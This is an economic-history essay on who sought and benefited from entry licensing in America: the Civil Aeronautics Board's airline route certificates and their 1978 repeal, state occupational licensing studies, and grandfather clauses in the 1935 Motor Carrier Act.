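From 1938 to 1978, an American airline needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity to fly scheduled passengers between states, and a federal board could refuse one to a safe and well-financed applicant. Radio regulators could justify licensing by a real shortage, because two stations in one city cannot share a frequency, but two airlines can easily fly between the same two cities. Airline executives had asked for the certificate system, and forty years later most of them still wanted to keep it.

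### Why the airlines wanted regulation

The first American airlines depended on Post Office mail contracts. Van der Linden argues in *Airlines and Air Mail* (2002) that these contracts already amounted to regulation. Walter Folger Brown, postmaster general under President Hoover, used them to build up a few well-financed companies. Between May 1930 and May 1932, the mail routes grew from 14,659 miles to 26,754. About 4,500 of those miles were extensions of existing contracts, which other airlines could not bid on.

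After the Democrats took office in 1933, Senator Hugo Black of Alabama investigated the airmail contracts and told a radio audience that four companies controlled more than 90 per cent of the money. On 9 February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled every domestic contract and ordered the Army to fly the mail. Twelve Army pilots died within a few weeks, eight of them in training. By April the Post Office was taking bids from private airlines again, and it gave most of the routes to the companies that had flown them before.

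Airline executives now knew that they could lose their main source of income overnight. The Air Mail Act of 1934 did little to reassure them. According to *About the Non-Skeds*, a history sympathetic to the charter airlines, the act kept competitive bidding and let the Interstate Commerce Commission control the rates. An airline could spend years developing a route and then lose the mail contract to a lower bidder, unless the postmaster general chose to extend the contract.

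During the 1934 hearings, William Patterson, the president of United Air Lines, asked for an independent aviation body that could award "Federal certificates of convenience and necessity". Ernest Breech of North American Aviation, a holding company with airline interests, also wanted a special commission. He feared that unscrupulous promoters would take over routes that responsible companies had pioneered.

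Braniff, a smaller airline, had long complained that the Post Office's requirement of six months' flying experience shut it out of the bidding. Once it was well established, it sent a lawyer to ask the Senate committee to keep out newcomers with less than six months' experience. He wanted the committee to prefer experienced operators to "an organized paper company".

Wallin (2023), in *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*, calls the 1938 law unique because the airlines initiated it, but broadcasters had asked for much the same thing in 1925. The claim that the airlines initiated the law is more plausible, because Paul Henderson, a United vice-president, had been calling for federal regulation for about six years by 1934. But that spring Roosevelt also proposed that the Interstate Commerce Commission judge the public convenience and necessity of new mail routes,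 so the idea had support in the White House too.

Later disputes in Congress were partly about who would control the new agency. Time's *Civil Aeronautics Authority* reported that Senator Pat McCarran wanted to keep aviation outside the president's control, while Representative Clarence Lea's bill put it under the executive branch. The Post Office and the Commerce Department stood to lose power.

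### How an airline got a route

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 set two tests for an airline applying for a certificate. The airline had to be "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service, and the public convenience and necessity had to require it. The first test resembles safety certification, and the second is entry licensing.

Congress gave decisions on route certificates to a five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority, which Roosevelt reorganised in 1940 as the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress told the Authority to treat competition as desirable only "to the extent necessary" to develop a sound air transport system. Sixteen airlines that were already flying received their certificates almost automatically. A permanent certificate had no expiry date, unlike a mail contract or a radio licence.

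A newcomer had to apply in writing for particular routes. The Board then gave public notice and held a hearing, where any interested person, including the airlines already on the route, could object. If several airlines wanted a route that could support only one of them, the Board had to hear their applications together. The courts took this rule from a dispute over radio licences, as the Second Circuit recounted in *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959).

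*40 Years of Airline Deregulation* (Keller, 2018) describes route cases that lasted months or years, in which airlines appealed to protect their most profitable routes. Chuck Stichweh, who worked in Delta's economic research department, commented on the article that he had spent 17 years trying to win new routes and "keep competition off of Delta's existing routes". No airline flew nonstop between Denver and Atlanta, already two of the country's largest hubs, until July 1977.

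Airlines also had to publish their fares and give 30 days' notice of any change, which the Board could approve or reject. Charging anything other than the published fare was illegal, so an airline could not win passengers with a secret discount, and its rivals had a month to respond to an open one. Airlines on the same route charged essentially the same fare for the same class of service.

The Board often used its power over routes to help weak airlines. In 1944 it let National compete with Eastern between New York and Florida, which Keller thinks saved National from probable bankruptcy. In 1969 it gave the struggling Northeast a route from Miami to Los Angeles, although Northeast had no aircraft designed to fly that far. Northeast soon cut its three daily round trips to one, and in 1972 it merged with Delta. Awards like these protected the industry as a whole at the expense of stronger airlines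 that might have wanted the same routes.

At least in the early years, restricting entry had a public justification, because the government subsidised airlines according to their financial need. If a new competitor took $1 million of revenue from a subsidised airline and the airline's costs fell by only $600,000, taxpayers might have to make up the other $400,000. This justification was much weaker for busy routes where passengers alone could support two airlines.

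### Forty years without a new trunk carrier

In forty years, the Board admitted no new trunk carriers, the major airlines that flew scheduled services between large cities in different states. It did admit other kinds of airlines, although critics usually say it admitted none at all. Ascik (1978) reported in *Airline Deregulation*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that 79 airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950 and that the Board had granted none. Many of these applicants had offered lower fares.

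Other accounts say that the Board refused nearly one hundred petitions. That figure is compatible with Ascik's 79 because it starts in 1938, covering twelve more years, and counts petitions instead of airlines, so a company that applied twice would appear twice. The difference of about twenty is hard to check because neither figure comes with a list of applicants by year. Some of Ascik's 79 may also have given up before the Board decided.

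Mergers removed Colonial, Mid-Continent, Northeast and others, reducing the number of domestic trunk carriers from 15 at the end of the Second World War to 11 in 1978. By Ascik's figures, air travel was by then more than 240 times its 1938 level. No airline had a monopoly, and the largest, United, had 19.9 per cent of the market.

After the war, the Board gave certificates to more than two dozen local-service airlines so that smaller towns could have flights, and it subsidised them. Some never flew and others soon failed or merged, but eight were left in 1978. Ascik counted 86 new airlines since 1938, so *About the Non-Skeds* goes too far in saying that the Board never licensed "a single new interstate airline".

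At first these airlines mostly fed passengers to the trunk carriers. By the end of 1967 nearly all of them had small jets, and the Board began to let them compete on better routes, partly to reduce the subsidies they needed. North Central began flying nonstop between Minneapolis and Chicago, and Ozark between Chicago and St Louis. Passengers on such routes therefore had another airline to choose from, though the Board had selected which one.

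The charter airlines fared worse. After World War II, former military pilots bought surplus transport planes cheaply and began selling seats on unscheduled flights, under an exemption the Board had intended for small operators such as crop dusters. In the early 1950s about 63 of the larger ones regularly carried passengers, some on the scheduled airlines' routes at much lower fares.

The Board had registered 142 large charter airlines by 1948, when it stopped accepting more. It then tightened the rules for them and spent over a decade investigating whether they should have certificates. In 1951 the Senate's small business committee wrote that the scheduled airlines "took an active interest in these efforts to eliminate" them. By 1962 only 30 still held authority. Congress gave them a permanent place as charter carriers that year, after hearings the year before on *Limited Air Carrier Certificates*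 (U.S. House of Representatives, 1961). The Board approved 15 of the 27 that applied for interim authority.

This is the best evidence of capture in the Board's own conduct, but safety concerns complicate it. The charter airlines did not have to meet the same safety and service requirements as the scheduled ones, and scandals over safety and service in the late 1950s helped persuade Congress to restructure the business. Some of the 112 charter airlines that disappeared between 1948 and 1962 probably deserved to close.

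The Board did not always side with the scheduled airlines. It later allowed charter airlines to carry passengers on "inclusive tours", or package holidays, and three established airlines sued. The court ruled for them in *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, holding that the Board had no power to permit such tours.

### Airlines that flew within one state

The 1938 Act covered flights between states, as well as flights between two places in the same state that left its airspace on the way. An airline that stayed inside California needed no federal certificate and could set its fares without the Board's approval, which gave economists an unusually good way to compare regulated and unregulated fares. The economist William Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, concluded that the Board had let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 per cent more than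 they would have without regulation.

By the 1970s Texas also had a large unregulated airline, Southwest. Ascik reported that the airlines in both states charged about half the Board's fares, which matches the top of Jordan's range. At the bottom of the range, a flight that cost $30 under the Board's rules would have cost $20 without them.

Jordan traced the lower fares to lower costs. The California airlines filled more of their seats and fitted more seats into each plane, usually 5 to 10 per cent more when both groups flew the same model in an all-coach layout. Most flew only one kind of aircraft to a few airports, which kept their operations simple. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA), the largest of them, never served more than five airports at a time before 1965.

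| Measure | Airlines within one state | Trunk carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seats filled (trunks: coach only), 12-year average to 1965 | 71.2% (California) | 59.1% |
| Miles flown by paying passengers per employee, 1965 | 804,000 (PSA) | 333,000 |
| Operating revenue per employee, 1965 | $32,500 (PSA) | $22,200 |
| Labour's share of total costs, 1973–74 | 26% (Air California), 28% (Southwest) | 44% |

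The trunk carriers also hauled more cargo and sold first-class seats, so the passenger figures overstate PSA's advantage. The revenue figures understate it, because PSA charged less for each mile. After allowing for both, Jordan estimated that PSA produced about twice as much per employee as the average trunk carrier and almost 60 per cent more than Western, a trunk carrier that did much of its business in California.

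Opponents of reform objected that a few busy routes in California or Texas were a poor guide to the whole country. The airlines there had no duty to serve small towns, and their crews rarely had to spend a night away from home. Jordan had a partial answer to this objection as it applied to the local airlines' full planes. He found that they filled more of their seats than the trunk carriers did on the same three main California routes, because they matched their schedules more closely to demand.

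The California airlines also benefited from the regulation of other airlines. In the 1950s they mainly flew old aircraft bought cheaply from the trunk carriers or the government. Jordan thought the trunk carriers replaced their planes early because they could not compete on price. If every American airline had been free to cut fares, more of them would have kept their old planes, and the California companies would have had to pay more for theirs. National deregulation might therefore have removed part of their cost advantage in those years.

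The period of open competition that Jordan studied in California ended in 1965, and the state's utilities commission then effectively closed the main routes to new airlines. Competition had been rough before then. California Central, once the state's most important airline, began bankruptcy proceedings in January 1954 after a 37-day strike and a pay rise that made it hard to match its rivals' low fares.

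### Why high fares did not bring high profits

Over the five years before Ascik's paper, the airlines earned an average return of only 3.6 per cent on their investment, when the Board's rules allowed 12 per cent. Returns were this low even though the trunk carriers had few new competitors, fares were well above the unregulated level, and air traffic had grown by 12.7 per cent a year between 1946 and 1974. Delta and Northwest did well, while Eastern, TWA and Pan American often struggled.

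Jordan's explanation begins with a clause in the 1938 Act that barred the Board from using a certificate to limit an airline's schedules or equipment. Airlines that could not compete on price could still compete with extra flights, newer planes and better meals.

Suppose 600 people a day fly between two cities at a fixed fare of $60. Each flight uses a 100-seat plane and costs $3,000. With eight flights a day, the planes are three-quarters full, and the airlines together take in $36,000, spend $24,000 and keep $12,000. But each airline can attract some of its rival's passengers by adding a departure. If they keep adding departures until there are 12 flights a day, the planes are half empty and the airlines make no profit, because their costs have risen to $36,000.

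If the airlines had competed on price instead, they could have kept the eight flights and cut the fare to $40 before their profit disappeared. Passengers on the 12 flights therefore paid $20 more each for a wider choice of departures and often an empty seat beside them. Business travellers may have thought this worth $20, but a family that drove because it could not afford to fly had no way to buy the cheaper service.

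Half-empty planes were common. Keller puts the percentage of seats usually filled in the 1960s and 1970s in the low to mid 50s. Jordan calculated that the trunk carriers could have saved about $315 million a year, or $1.90 per passenger, by filling 25 per cent more of their seats and keeping each plane for 17.5 years instead of 14. The estimate covers only the cost of replacing aircraft, so the full saving would have been larger.

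Other groups received some of the money. Jordan argued that airline employees could demand higher wages because no cheaper airline could enter and threaten their jobs, and because their employers could agree on higher fares through the Board. He expected aircraft manufacturers to gain too, because airlines replaced their fleets quickly. The evidence on wages is only suggestive, since labour's larger share of the trunk carriers' costs could reflect higher pay, overstaffing or older workforces.

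An incumbent's profits are therefore a poor test of whether entry licensing raised prices. In Stigler's terms, the airlines had obtained price-fixing and control over entry, but they could not stop each other from spending the proceeds. The Board later approved a few agreements between airlines to cut flights, which Jordan considered a late and limited remedy.

### The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978

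In early 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts held hearings on the Board's policies, prompted by new Board guidelines that would have ended cheap charter fares across the Atlantic. The Board's own review committee then recommended deregulation, and the new Board chairman, John Robson, proposed letting airlines start and stop service on selected routes without permission. President Gerald Ford's administration sent a bill to Congress that October, and Kennedy introduced a tougher one in May 1976.

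Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist who wanted markets to set fares, became chairman of the Board in June 1977. That October the Senate Commerce Committee approved a reform bill by 11 votes to 2. The bill relaxed the test for a new route from being required by the public convenience and necessity to being consistent with it. But to give incumbents time to adjust, it let each airline enter only one new route automatically in the first year and let each existing carrier close three of its own routes to such entrants.

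President Jimmy Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978. It gradually relaxed the Board's control and provided for the Board's eventual abolition.

Keller writes that some airlines supported the law wholeheartedly, others had mixed feelings, and those with high costs feared the new competition. *About the Non-Skeds* says that industry leaders dreaded deregulation "with few exceptions". Most of the airlines' lenders also opposed it, according to Ascik, because they thought uncertainty would frighten investors away.

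Stichweh recalled that Delta staff visited cities with marginal traffic to ask local leaders whether they favoured deregulation. If the leaders said yes, the staff remarked that Delta would probably stop serving their city once the law passed. This is one man's memory, but it shows how an airline could recruit allies who had no financial stake in it.

An airline could also have good reasons to support the law. The Board had often given valuable routes to weak companies, and a strong airline that had been passed over might expect to do better without the Board.

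In February 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, made the best-known contemporary estimate of the benefit to travellers. It concluded that looser regulation could save them $1.4 billion a year, or roughly $8 for each of the 166 million passengers the trunk carriers boarded in 1974. Opponents said that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions and that fares would rise again after a period of cut-throat competition. The forecast's accuracy depended on whether airlines across the country could operate as cheaply as those in California and Texas.

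### What the repeal means for capture theory

The theory that the airlines controlled their regulator does not easily explain how Congress could abolish the system against the wishes of most of them, or why the Board's own chairmen helped. Stigler could have explained the chairmen's help by noting that by 1977 the Board's political support came from a White House and leading senators who wanted lower fares. But that would not explain why politicians had stopped listening to the industry.

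Peltzman conceded much of this objection when he divided Stigler's thesis in two. In a 2021 ProMarket essay, he adds that companies have a reason to resist almost any large change in regulation, because they have spent years learning how to deal with a particular agency and a new system makes that knowledge worthless. Delta's route experts are an example. If Peltzman is right, the airlines' opposition to deregulation in 1978 is weak evidence that regulation had made them rich, and an industry's opposition to a new law is weak evidence that the law would do it lasting harm.

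Jordan's findings suggest another defence. By the 1970s most of the extra income from high fares had gone into empty seats, new planes and perhaps wages, so the airlines had less profit to protect. A high-cost airline still had reason to fight deregulation because it had built up its costs expecting high fares, much like the driver who borrowed to buy his taxi permit.

However, low profits do not explain why deregulation came when it did. By Jordan's account, the airlines also had low profits or losses for a time before the mid-1950s, and the Board survived. Peltzman's explanation, that inflation in the 1970s made falling prices valuable to politicians, fits the timing better. But inflation is not part of Stigler's theory, so the theory cannot explain by itself why the airlines lost.

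## Occupational licensing

Congress scrapped the airline certificates after forty years, but American states have rarely repealed an occupational licence. Alabama abolished its barber board and for decades was the only state that did not license barbers. According to Lehigh Business, the legislature brought the licence back in 2013.

Wright reports in *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War* that American governments of that period required a modern licence only of doctors, lawyers and ship pilots. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces the licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. They estimate that licensed occupations employed about 6 per cent of American workers in 1950 and employ more than 20 per cent today. Morris Kleiner, one of the team, had published broadly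 similar estimates with the economist Alan Krueger in 2010.

### How a trade gets its licence

Trades usually become licensed because their own practitioners ask for it. Practitioners form a state association, which drafts a bill and finds a legislator to introduce it. The resulting law normally creates a board to set the schooling and the examination and to act against people who work without a licence. Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, note that members of the early boards came largely from the occupation itself. More recently, funeral directors held five of the seven seats on Oklahoma's funeral board and six of seven on Tennessee's, according to *Thinkers of Freedom and IJ* by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing. Such board members help set the test for their future competitors, and people already in a trade when the law passes often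 do not have to take it.

Formally, most of these licences work like safety certification, because the board must admit everyone who qualifies. But Carollo and colleagues cite some historical evidence that boards used examinations to limit numbers. If 200 people apply and a board wants only 100 new dentists, it can set the pass mark so that half of them fail. A rejected applicant would find it hard to prove that the board had set the mark to limit numbers rather than to test competence.

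Milton Friedman, a Chicago economist like Stigler, made the best-known complaint about this process in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He observed that customers cheated by a practitioner rarely asked legislators to license the occupation. Instead, "the pressure invariably comes from members of the occupation itself" (reprinted by AIER, a free-market research institute).

Midwifery is an exception to Friedman's claim that the pressure to license an occupation "invariably" comes from its own members. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) recounts how public health officials and doctors, who competed with midwives, pressed states to license midwives early in the twentieth century. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had too little political influence to resist. Friedman was still right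 that customers did not lead the campaign.

A trade may also have more than one reason to ask for licensing. Law and Kim repeat a story from a 1952 report by the Council of State Governments, in which a governor asked a trade's representatives whether they wanted to protect the public or to create a monopoly and raise prices. Their spokesman smiled and said they wanted "a little of each". The story may be apocryphal, since it leaves out the governor's name and the trade.

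### Which trades got licences, and when

A patient usually cannot tell a competent surgeon from a fraud before the operation. If frauds charge less, they can drive good surgeons out of business, so good surgeons and patients can both gain from a licence. Law and Kim point out that this makes much of the usual evidence for capture ambiguous. Practitioners will support a licence, fewer people will enter the trade and pay will rise whether the licence solves an information problem or merely restricts competition. Service quality should improve only if the licence solves an information problem.

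Law and Kim, like Stigler, looked at when states licensed occupations, covering 11 of them from 1880 to 1930. They measured the information problem by the share of people living in cities, where customers know less about practitioners, and a trade's political strength by its number of practitioners per head of population. States with a larger share of people in cities licensed architects, lawyers, physicians and veterinarians earlier. States with more practitioners per head licensed eight of the 11 occupations earlier, including barbers, nurses and plumbers.

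Political strength therefore predicted licensing in twice as many occupations as the information problem did, yet Law and Kim concluded from what happened afterwards that the information explanation fitted the period better. Licensing slowed growth in the number of practitioners only among architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians. Except for architects, these are people whom customers hire directly and whose mistakes can do serious harm. Licences for barbers, plumbers and teachers kept out few people, if any.

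This is weaker support than it looks, because Law and Kim suggest that many early laws set low standards or that boards enforced them badly. A barbers' association that tried and failed to keep out competitors would have left the same record as one that only wanted better hygiene.

Carollo and colleagues studied far more laws and measured risk more directly. They used descriptions of each occupation's tasks to score how serious a mistake would be, how complex the work was and how closely workers dealt with other people. An occupation one standard deviation above average for the seriousness of mistakes was about 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020. (A standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread.) States also tended to regulate the riskier occupations first. Barbers and cosmetologists are the notable exceptions, since every state licenses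 them even though they score below average on both risk and complexity.

Risk explains only part of the pattern. For nine occupations, including dentists, lawyers and estate agents, the researchers recorded when practitioners in each state formed an association. Within five years of that date, the probability that the state regulated the occupation rose by 20 percentage points. The researchers call this plausibly causal, though practitioners might form an association because they already expect a law, in which case some of the laws would have passed anyway.

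The evidence on immigration is harder to explain as consumer protection. Among occupations that states first regulated before 1940, laws came earlier where practitioners faced more competition from recent immigrants. In a June 2026 revision of the paper, Carollo and colleagues used a statistical method meant to isolate immigration that did not depend on conditions in the trade itself, and again found that more competition made regulation more likely. The arrival of immigrant barbers did not make haircuts more dangerous, although customers may have found it harder to judge a dentist who had trained abroad.

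States also had the milder option of reserving a title for people who had passed a test while letting anyone do the work. A customer could then choose between a "registered" decorator and a cheaper one without the title. Some states passed such laws, or only required practitioners to register. States later replaced more than half of these milder laws with full licensing, and extremely rarely moved in the other direction.

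Licensing requirements have not always risen. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, says that boards tend to add requirements over time, but the increases it reports are modest. In Maryland, fees have risen by 3 per cent and education time by 6 per cent for occupations whose licences date from 2012 or earlier. Around 1900, some states required as much as three years' training for barbers, but most had cut this drastically by the 1930s.

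### Pay, prices and jobs

Kleiner and Krueger, among others, have found that licensed workers tend to earn more. But licensed workers also tend to have more training, so a simple comparison of pay can mislead. The economist Samuel Dodini compared people in the same occupation on either side of a state border, where only one state required a licence. The licensed workers earned about 8 per cent more, according to Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries*. He also found that when the share of licensed workers with similar skills rose by 10 percentage points, earnings across all occupations were 1.6 to 2.3 per cent lower. People who cannot get into a licensed trade presumably compete for the remaining jobs.

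Licensing may improve a service as well as raise pay, so higher pay alone does not show whether a licence is worth having. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to weigh both effects. They studied occupations that some states license and others do not, and found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced the number of people employed. They also estimated the licence's value to customers, who will pay more for a service they trust, and to workers, who have to spend time and money to qualify.

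On average, licensing left both workers and customers worse off. For every $10 it added to the price of a service, customers' willingness to pay rose by only $8, and higher wages made up for only 60 per cent of what the licence cost workers. Kleiner and Soltas estimate the total loss at 12 per cent of the occupation's surplus, meaning its combined benefit to workers and customers. Workers bore 70 per cent of the loss.

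Some trades ask for licences even though licensing leaves the average worker worse off. The practitioners who ask are already trained, and if the law exempts them, they get the higher pay without the expense. Later entrants pay for the licence and earn little or nothing extra on balance, much like the driver who borrowed to buy his taxi permit.

Licences also make it harder for workers to move between states, because each state issues its own. Licensed workers are 36 percent less likely to move to another state than comparable workers without licences, according to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022), which draws on a paper by Kleiner and Janna Johnson.

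Kleiner and Soltas's estimates apply only to occupations that some states license and others do not. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* explains that they provide little evidence about medicine and law, which every state licenses, or about cashiers and waiters, whom no state licenses. This limits the findings because the case for a licence is probably strongest in occupations that every state licenses. Within their sample, Kleiner and Soltas found more favourable effects in the more widely licensed occupations.

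### Whether licensed work is better

The best evidence that a licence can save lives comes from the midwives whose competitors campaigned against them. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require midwives to hold a licence. Anderson and colleagues compared the change in maternal deaths after each state's law with the change over the same years in states that had not changed their laws. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent.

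Midwives attended perhaps 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If the whole improvement came among those births, deaths among them fell by about 18 per cent. If the laws had merely coincided with better hygiene in general, deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth should also have fallen when the laws were introduced, but the study found no such pattern.

State midwifery laws varied widely. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, without an examination. California required a diploma from a recognised school and an examination by the state's medical examiners, and barred midwives from using forceps or giving drugs. The study found no significant fall in the number of professional midwives despite these requirements, and the number may even have risen slightly.

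Doctors helped obtain a law that saved mothers' lives, but they competed with midwives and their motives were mixed at best. Their case against midwives was also weak. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, which caused about half of all maternal deaths at the time. Contemporary studies found that mothers were more likely to die if a doctor attended them than if a trained midwife did, partly because doctors carried infections from other patients.

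Some evidence also suggests a longer-term benefit. *Long-Term Health Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2023), which uses American death records from 1979 to 2020, links being born under a midwife licensing law with a 2.5 per cent reduction in cumulative mortality.

Medical licensing shows that a requirement can both improve quality and restrict supply. Law and Kim found that the rules that most reduced the number of physicians were those requiring two years of college before medical school and a four-year medical degree. These were also the rules most likely to produce better doctors. States with stricter requirements had fewer deaths from appendicitis and among infants and mothers, which good doctors could help prevent, but no fewer deaths from cancer, which doctors could not yet treat effectively. A legislator therefore could not have judged whether a rule was a safety measure by whether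 it kept people out.

However, Law and Kim had little data for some of these results. Anderson and colleagues note that the finding on maternal deaths is based on data from only two years, 1920 and 1930, so something else that changed in the stricter states could explain it.

Law and Kim also disputed the famous 1945 finding by Friedman and Simon Kuznets that physicians' high incomes were due to licensing. Using the same income data, for 1929 to 1932, Law and Kim found that physicians earned no more in states with stricter rules. This does not quite refute Friedman and Kuznets. By 1929 every state had most of the rules, and if doctors could move to where pay was best, a shortage would have raised incomes across the country, not just in the strict states.

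Studies of more recent rules have mostly found little or no gain in quality. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from the states that licensed dentists most strictly had no better teeth, although there was evidence that basic dental work cost more in those states. Kleiner and other colleagues found that barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs was unrelated to infant mortality but raised the price of children's check-ups.

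CLEAR's *Research*, a summary from an association of professional regulators, describes how researchers used Uber's records to compare drivers' ratings and behaviour on the road. Drivers who joined after Houston relaxed its licensing rules were indistinguishable from those who already had licences. But Uber already collects ratings from passengers, so a licence added less information than it would about an unfamiliar taxi driver.

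The Institute for Justice (2022) compared customers' ratings on the review site Yelp across state borders where licensing rules differed. Seven of its nine comparisons showed no significant difference in quality, and in the other two the state with the lighter rules did better. Customers can judge a haircut, but a licence is most useful for things they cannot see, such as whether the barber sterilised his tools.

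Ratings also leave out people who never bought the service. Friedman argued that licensing may force customers to choose between an expensive provider and none, which Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing* calls the "Cadillac effect". If a rule improved every electrician's work but doubled the price, and some families did their own wiring as a result, ratings would rise even as house fires increased. The midwife study avoids this problem because it counts every maternal death in a state, including deaths among women who had no midwife because of the law.

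The early and recent results are easier to reconcile if the first licence in an unregulated trade does more good than later refinements. In 1900 a woman with no training could call herself a midwife, and a basic test could rule out the worst. A modern state that adds another requirement for dentists is regulating people who already have degrees. The stakes differ too, since poor work in a trade such as hairdressing rarely kills anyone. Even for midwives, recent results are less striking. When American states began to license midwives who were not nurses, mothers gained more choice, and Kiser (2024) found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent, with little evidence of any effect on health.

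### Thousands of small gainers

Occupational licences mostly benefit individual workers, which limits what they can show about a few large companies. Suppose a state has 10,000 barbers who each earn $40,000, and a licence raises their pay by 8 per cent. Each gains $3,200 a year, and together they gain $32 million. No single barber would pay for a $100,000 lobbying campaign, but an association could fund it by collecting $10 from each of them. This is probably why the founding of an association made so much difference in the study by Carollo and colleagues. One company with $32 million at stake could pay for the campaign by itself.

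When a competitor closes, a barber benefits mainly from higher prices because his working hours limit how many extra customers he can serve, while a large company can also take over the competitor's customers. Licensing costs each barber about the same amount, whoever he works for, so this evidence is of little use for predicting how a fixed cost such as an audit would affect companies of very different sizes.

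Barbers and nurses also have votes in every legislative district, while a handful of companies must rely more on money and expertise. The success of the licensed trades may therefore overstate what a few companies could obtain if legislators respond mainly to votes, or understate it if money matters more.

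## Grandfather clauses in trucking and tobacco

A grandfather clause in a business law admits or exempts anyone operating on a set date, while newcomers must meet the full requirement. A barber licensing law, for example, might excuse barbers already at work from its new examination. The name comes from voting laws that southern states passed around 1900, which set literacy tests but exempted men whose ancestors had been able to vote before black men could.

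Legislators have legitimate reasons for such clauses. A firm that invested under the old rules can fairly complain if new ones make its investment worthless. Trade also has to continue while officials set up a new system. If every trucker in 1935 had needed a hearing before he could drive, much of the country's freight would have stopped moving. An exemption also wins over those most likely to fight the bill, which may be why Congress admitted sixteen airlines almost automatically in 1938. A transition period, which some AI laws use, is less generous because existing firms must eventually comply.

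### How the clause changes who wants the law

Suppose a town has 20 laundries. Each washes 10,000 loads a year at $10 a load, which earns its owner just enough to stay in business. The council proposes a fire-safety rule that would cost each laundry $10,000 a year. If the rule covers everyone, all 20 owners have reason to oppose it.

Now suppose the council exempts the existing laundries. Their costs stay the same, but a newcomer has to charge $11 a load to cover the safety equipment. As the town grows, the price can rise to $11 before anyone finds it worthwhile to open another laundry. The existing owners then each earn an extra $10,000 a year, or $200,000 in total, paid by their customers.

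The owners now have a reason to support the rule and even to ask for a stricter one. If the equipment cost $20,000 a year, the price could rise to $12 and their gain would double. The 20 oldest laundries, which may be the most likely to catch fire, still have no safety equipment. But the owners gain only if the town grows or some of the old laundries close. In a shrinking town, few new laundries would have opened anyway, so the clause is worth much less to them.

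Evidence from the licensed trades is consistent with this. In *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering*, Han and Kleiner (2016) found that the longer an occupation had been licensed, the more its continuing workers earned, including those admitted under a grandfather clause. Hours worked also rose with the length of licensing. Their 2021 version covers 15 occupations that every state licenses, over 75 years. They note that states exempt existing workers while raising the requirements for new ones, which could explain why the benefit builds up slowly. However, the results varied between occupations, and workers who stay in a trade for decades may be those who were doing well in it anyway.

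### Who asked for the Motor Carrier Act of 1935

Many states regulated truckers in the 1920s, but in March 1925 the Supreme Court put most trucking between states beyond their control. The railroads, whose rates the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated, were losing freight to truckers who could set their own. Even so, 37 bills to regulate trucks and buses failed before the mid-1930s, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The GAO thought the Depression finally led to regulation.

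The economist Thomas Gale Moore, writing for Econlib, credits the 1935 Act to lobbying by state regulators, the commission itself and especially the railroads. The drafting history largely supports him. The state regulators' association wrote the bill on which the Act was modelled, after working out an earlier version with separate committees of railroad executives and truckers.

The truckers on that committee came from an association founded by John Keeshin, who ran a large trucking company in Chicago. Keeshin described travelling the country to argue for federal regulation in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *The Motor Carrier Act of 1935* (1965), a collection of participants' memories. He complained of "chiselers" and of gypsy operators who hauled for whatever they could get. But his association soon became part of the larger American Trucking Associations, which opposed the state regulators'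 bill in 1934.

The truckers hesitated because they already had a gentler form of regulation. Under the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency, each industry could write its own code of business conduct, and the government would enforce it. At the American Trucking Associations' first convention, in October 1934, one member of its executive committee said he wanted the power to fix uniform rates. He favoured federal regulation only if truckers could get help with rates no other way, and he did not want the Interstate Commerce Commission to run it. Many truckers feared the commission would favour the railroads.

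In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the industry codes. According to the Cato Institute, the truckers' association then began supporting a federal law, but the committee member recalled that it had come to support the bill over a year, after many amendments. Congress passed the Act that August.

Truckers could not fix prices themselves, according to Clinton Reynolds, who ran buses and trucks in the Pacific Northwest. He recalled that operators sometimes met to agree on rates and then raced to the telephone to be the first to break the agreement. He also remembered the railroads obstructing the Act in Congress. Charles Morgan, who helped plan the Act for the government, counted the railroads among its "ardent proponents". Both men may be right, since a railroad could want trucks regulated and still fight over the terms.

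Morgan wrote that some members of Congress supported the Act because they wanted safer highways. But Don Smith, an executive at a Michigan trucking company, recalled that safety was "very little discussed" in the truckers' many meetings. Most of these men had done well under the Act, so their warm praise for it is weak evidence. Smith's admission is more credible because it did not flatter his industry.

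Thousands of other truckers benefited from the grandfather clause without asking for anything. Many owned a single vehicle and had never heard of the commission. When an official told a woman in Pennsylvania that she had not complied with the Act, she replied that she had belonged to the National Recovery Administration, "never got anything out of it", and did not think she wanted to join the Interstate Commerce Commission.

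### What a trucker had to prove

A trucker could get a certificate without showing that the public needed his service if he was "in bona fide operation" on 1 June 1935 and had operated ever since. The Supreme Court quoted the clause in an opinion reprinted by FindLaw. The date fell about ten weeks before the president signed the Act, so nobody could qualify by buying a truck at the last minute.

Only a few applications had arrived as the deadline approached, so the commission sent staff to explain the law at meetings around the country. More than 81,000 truckers then applied in time, and the total eventually reached about 88,000. Edwin Johnson, who was governor of Colorado and owned some trucks, was tired of losing money and sold them without applying for his grandfather rights.

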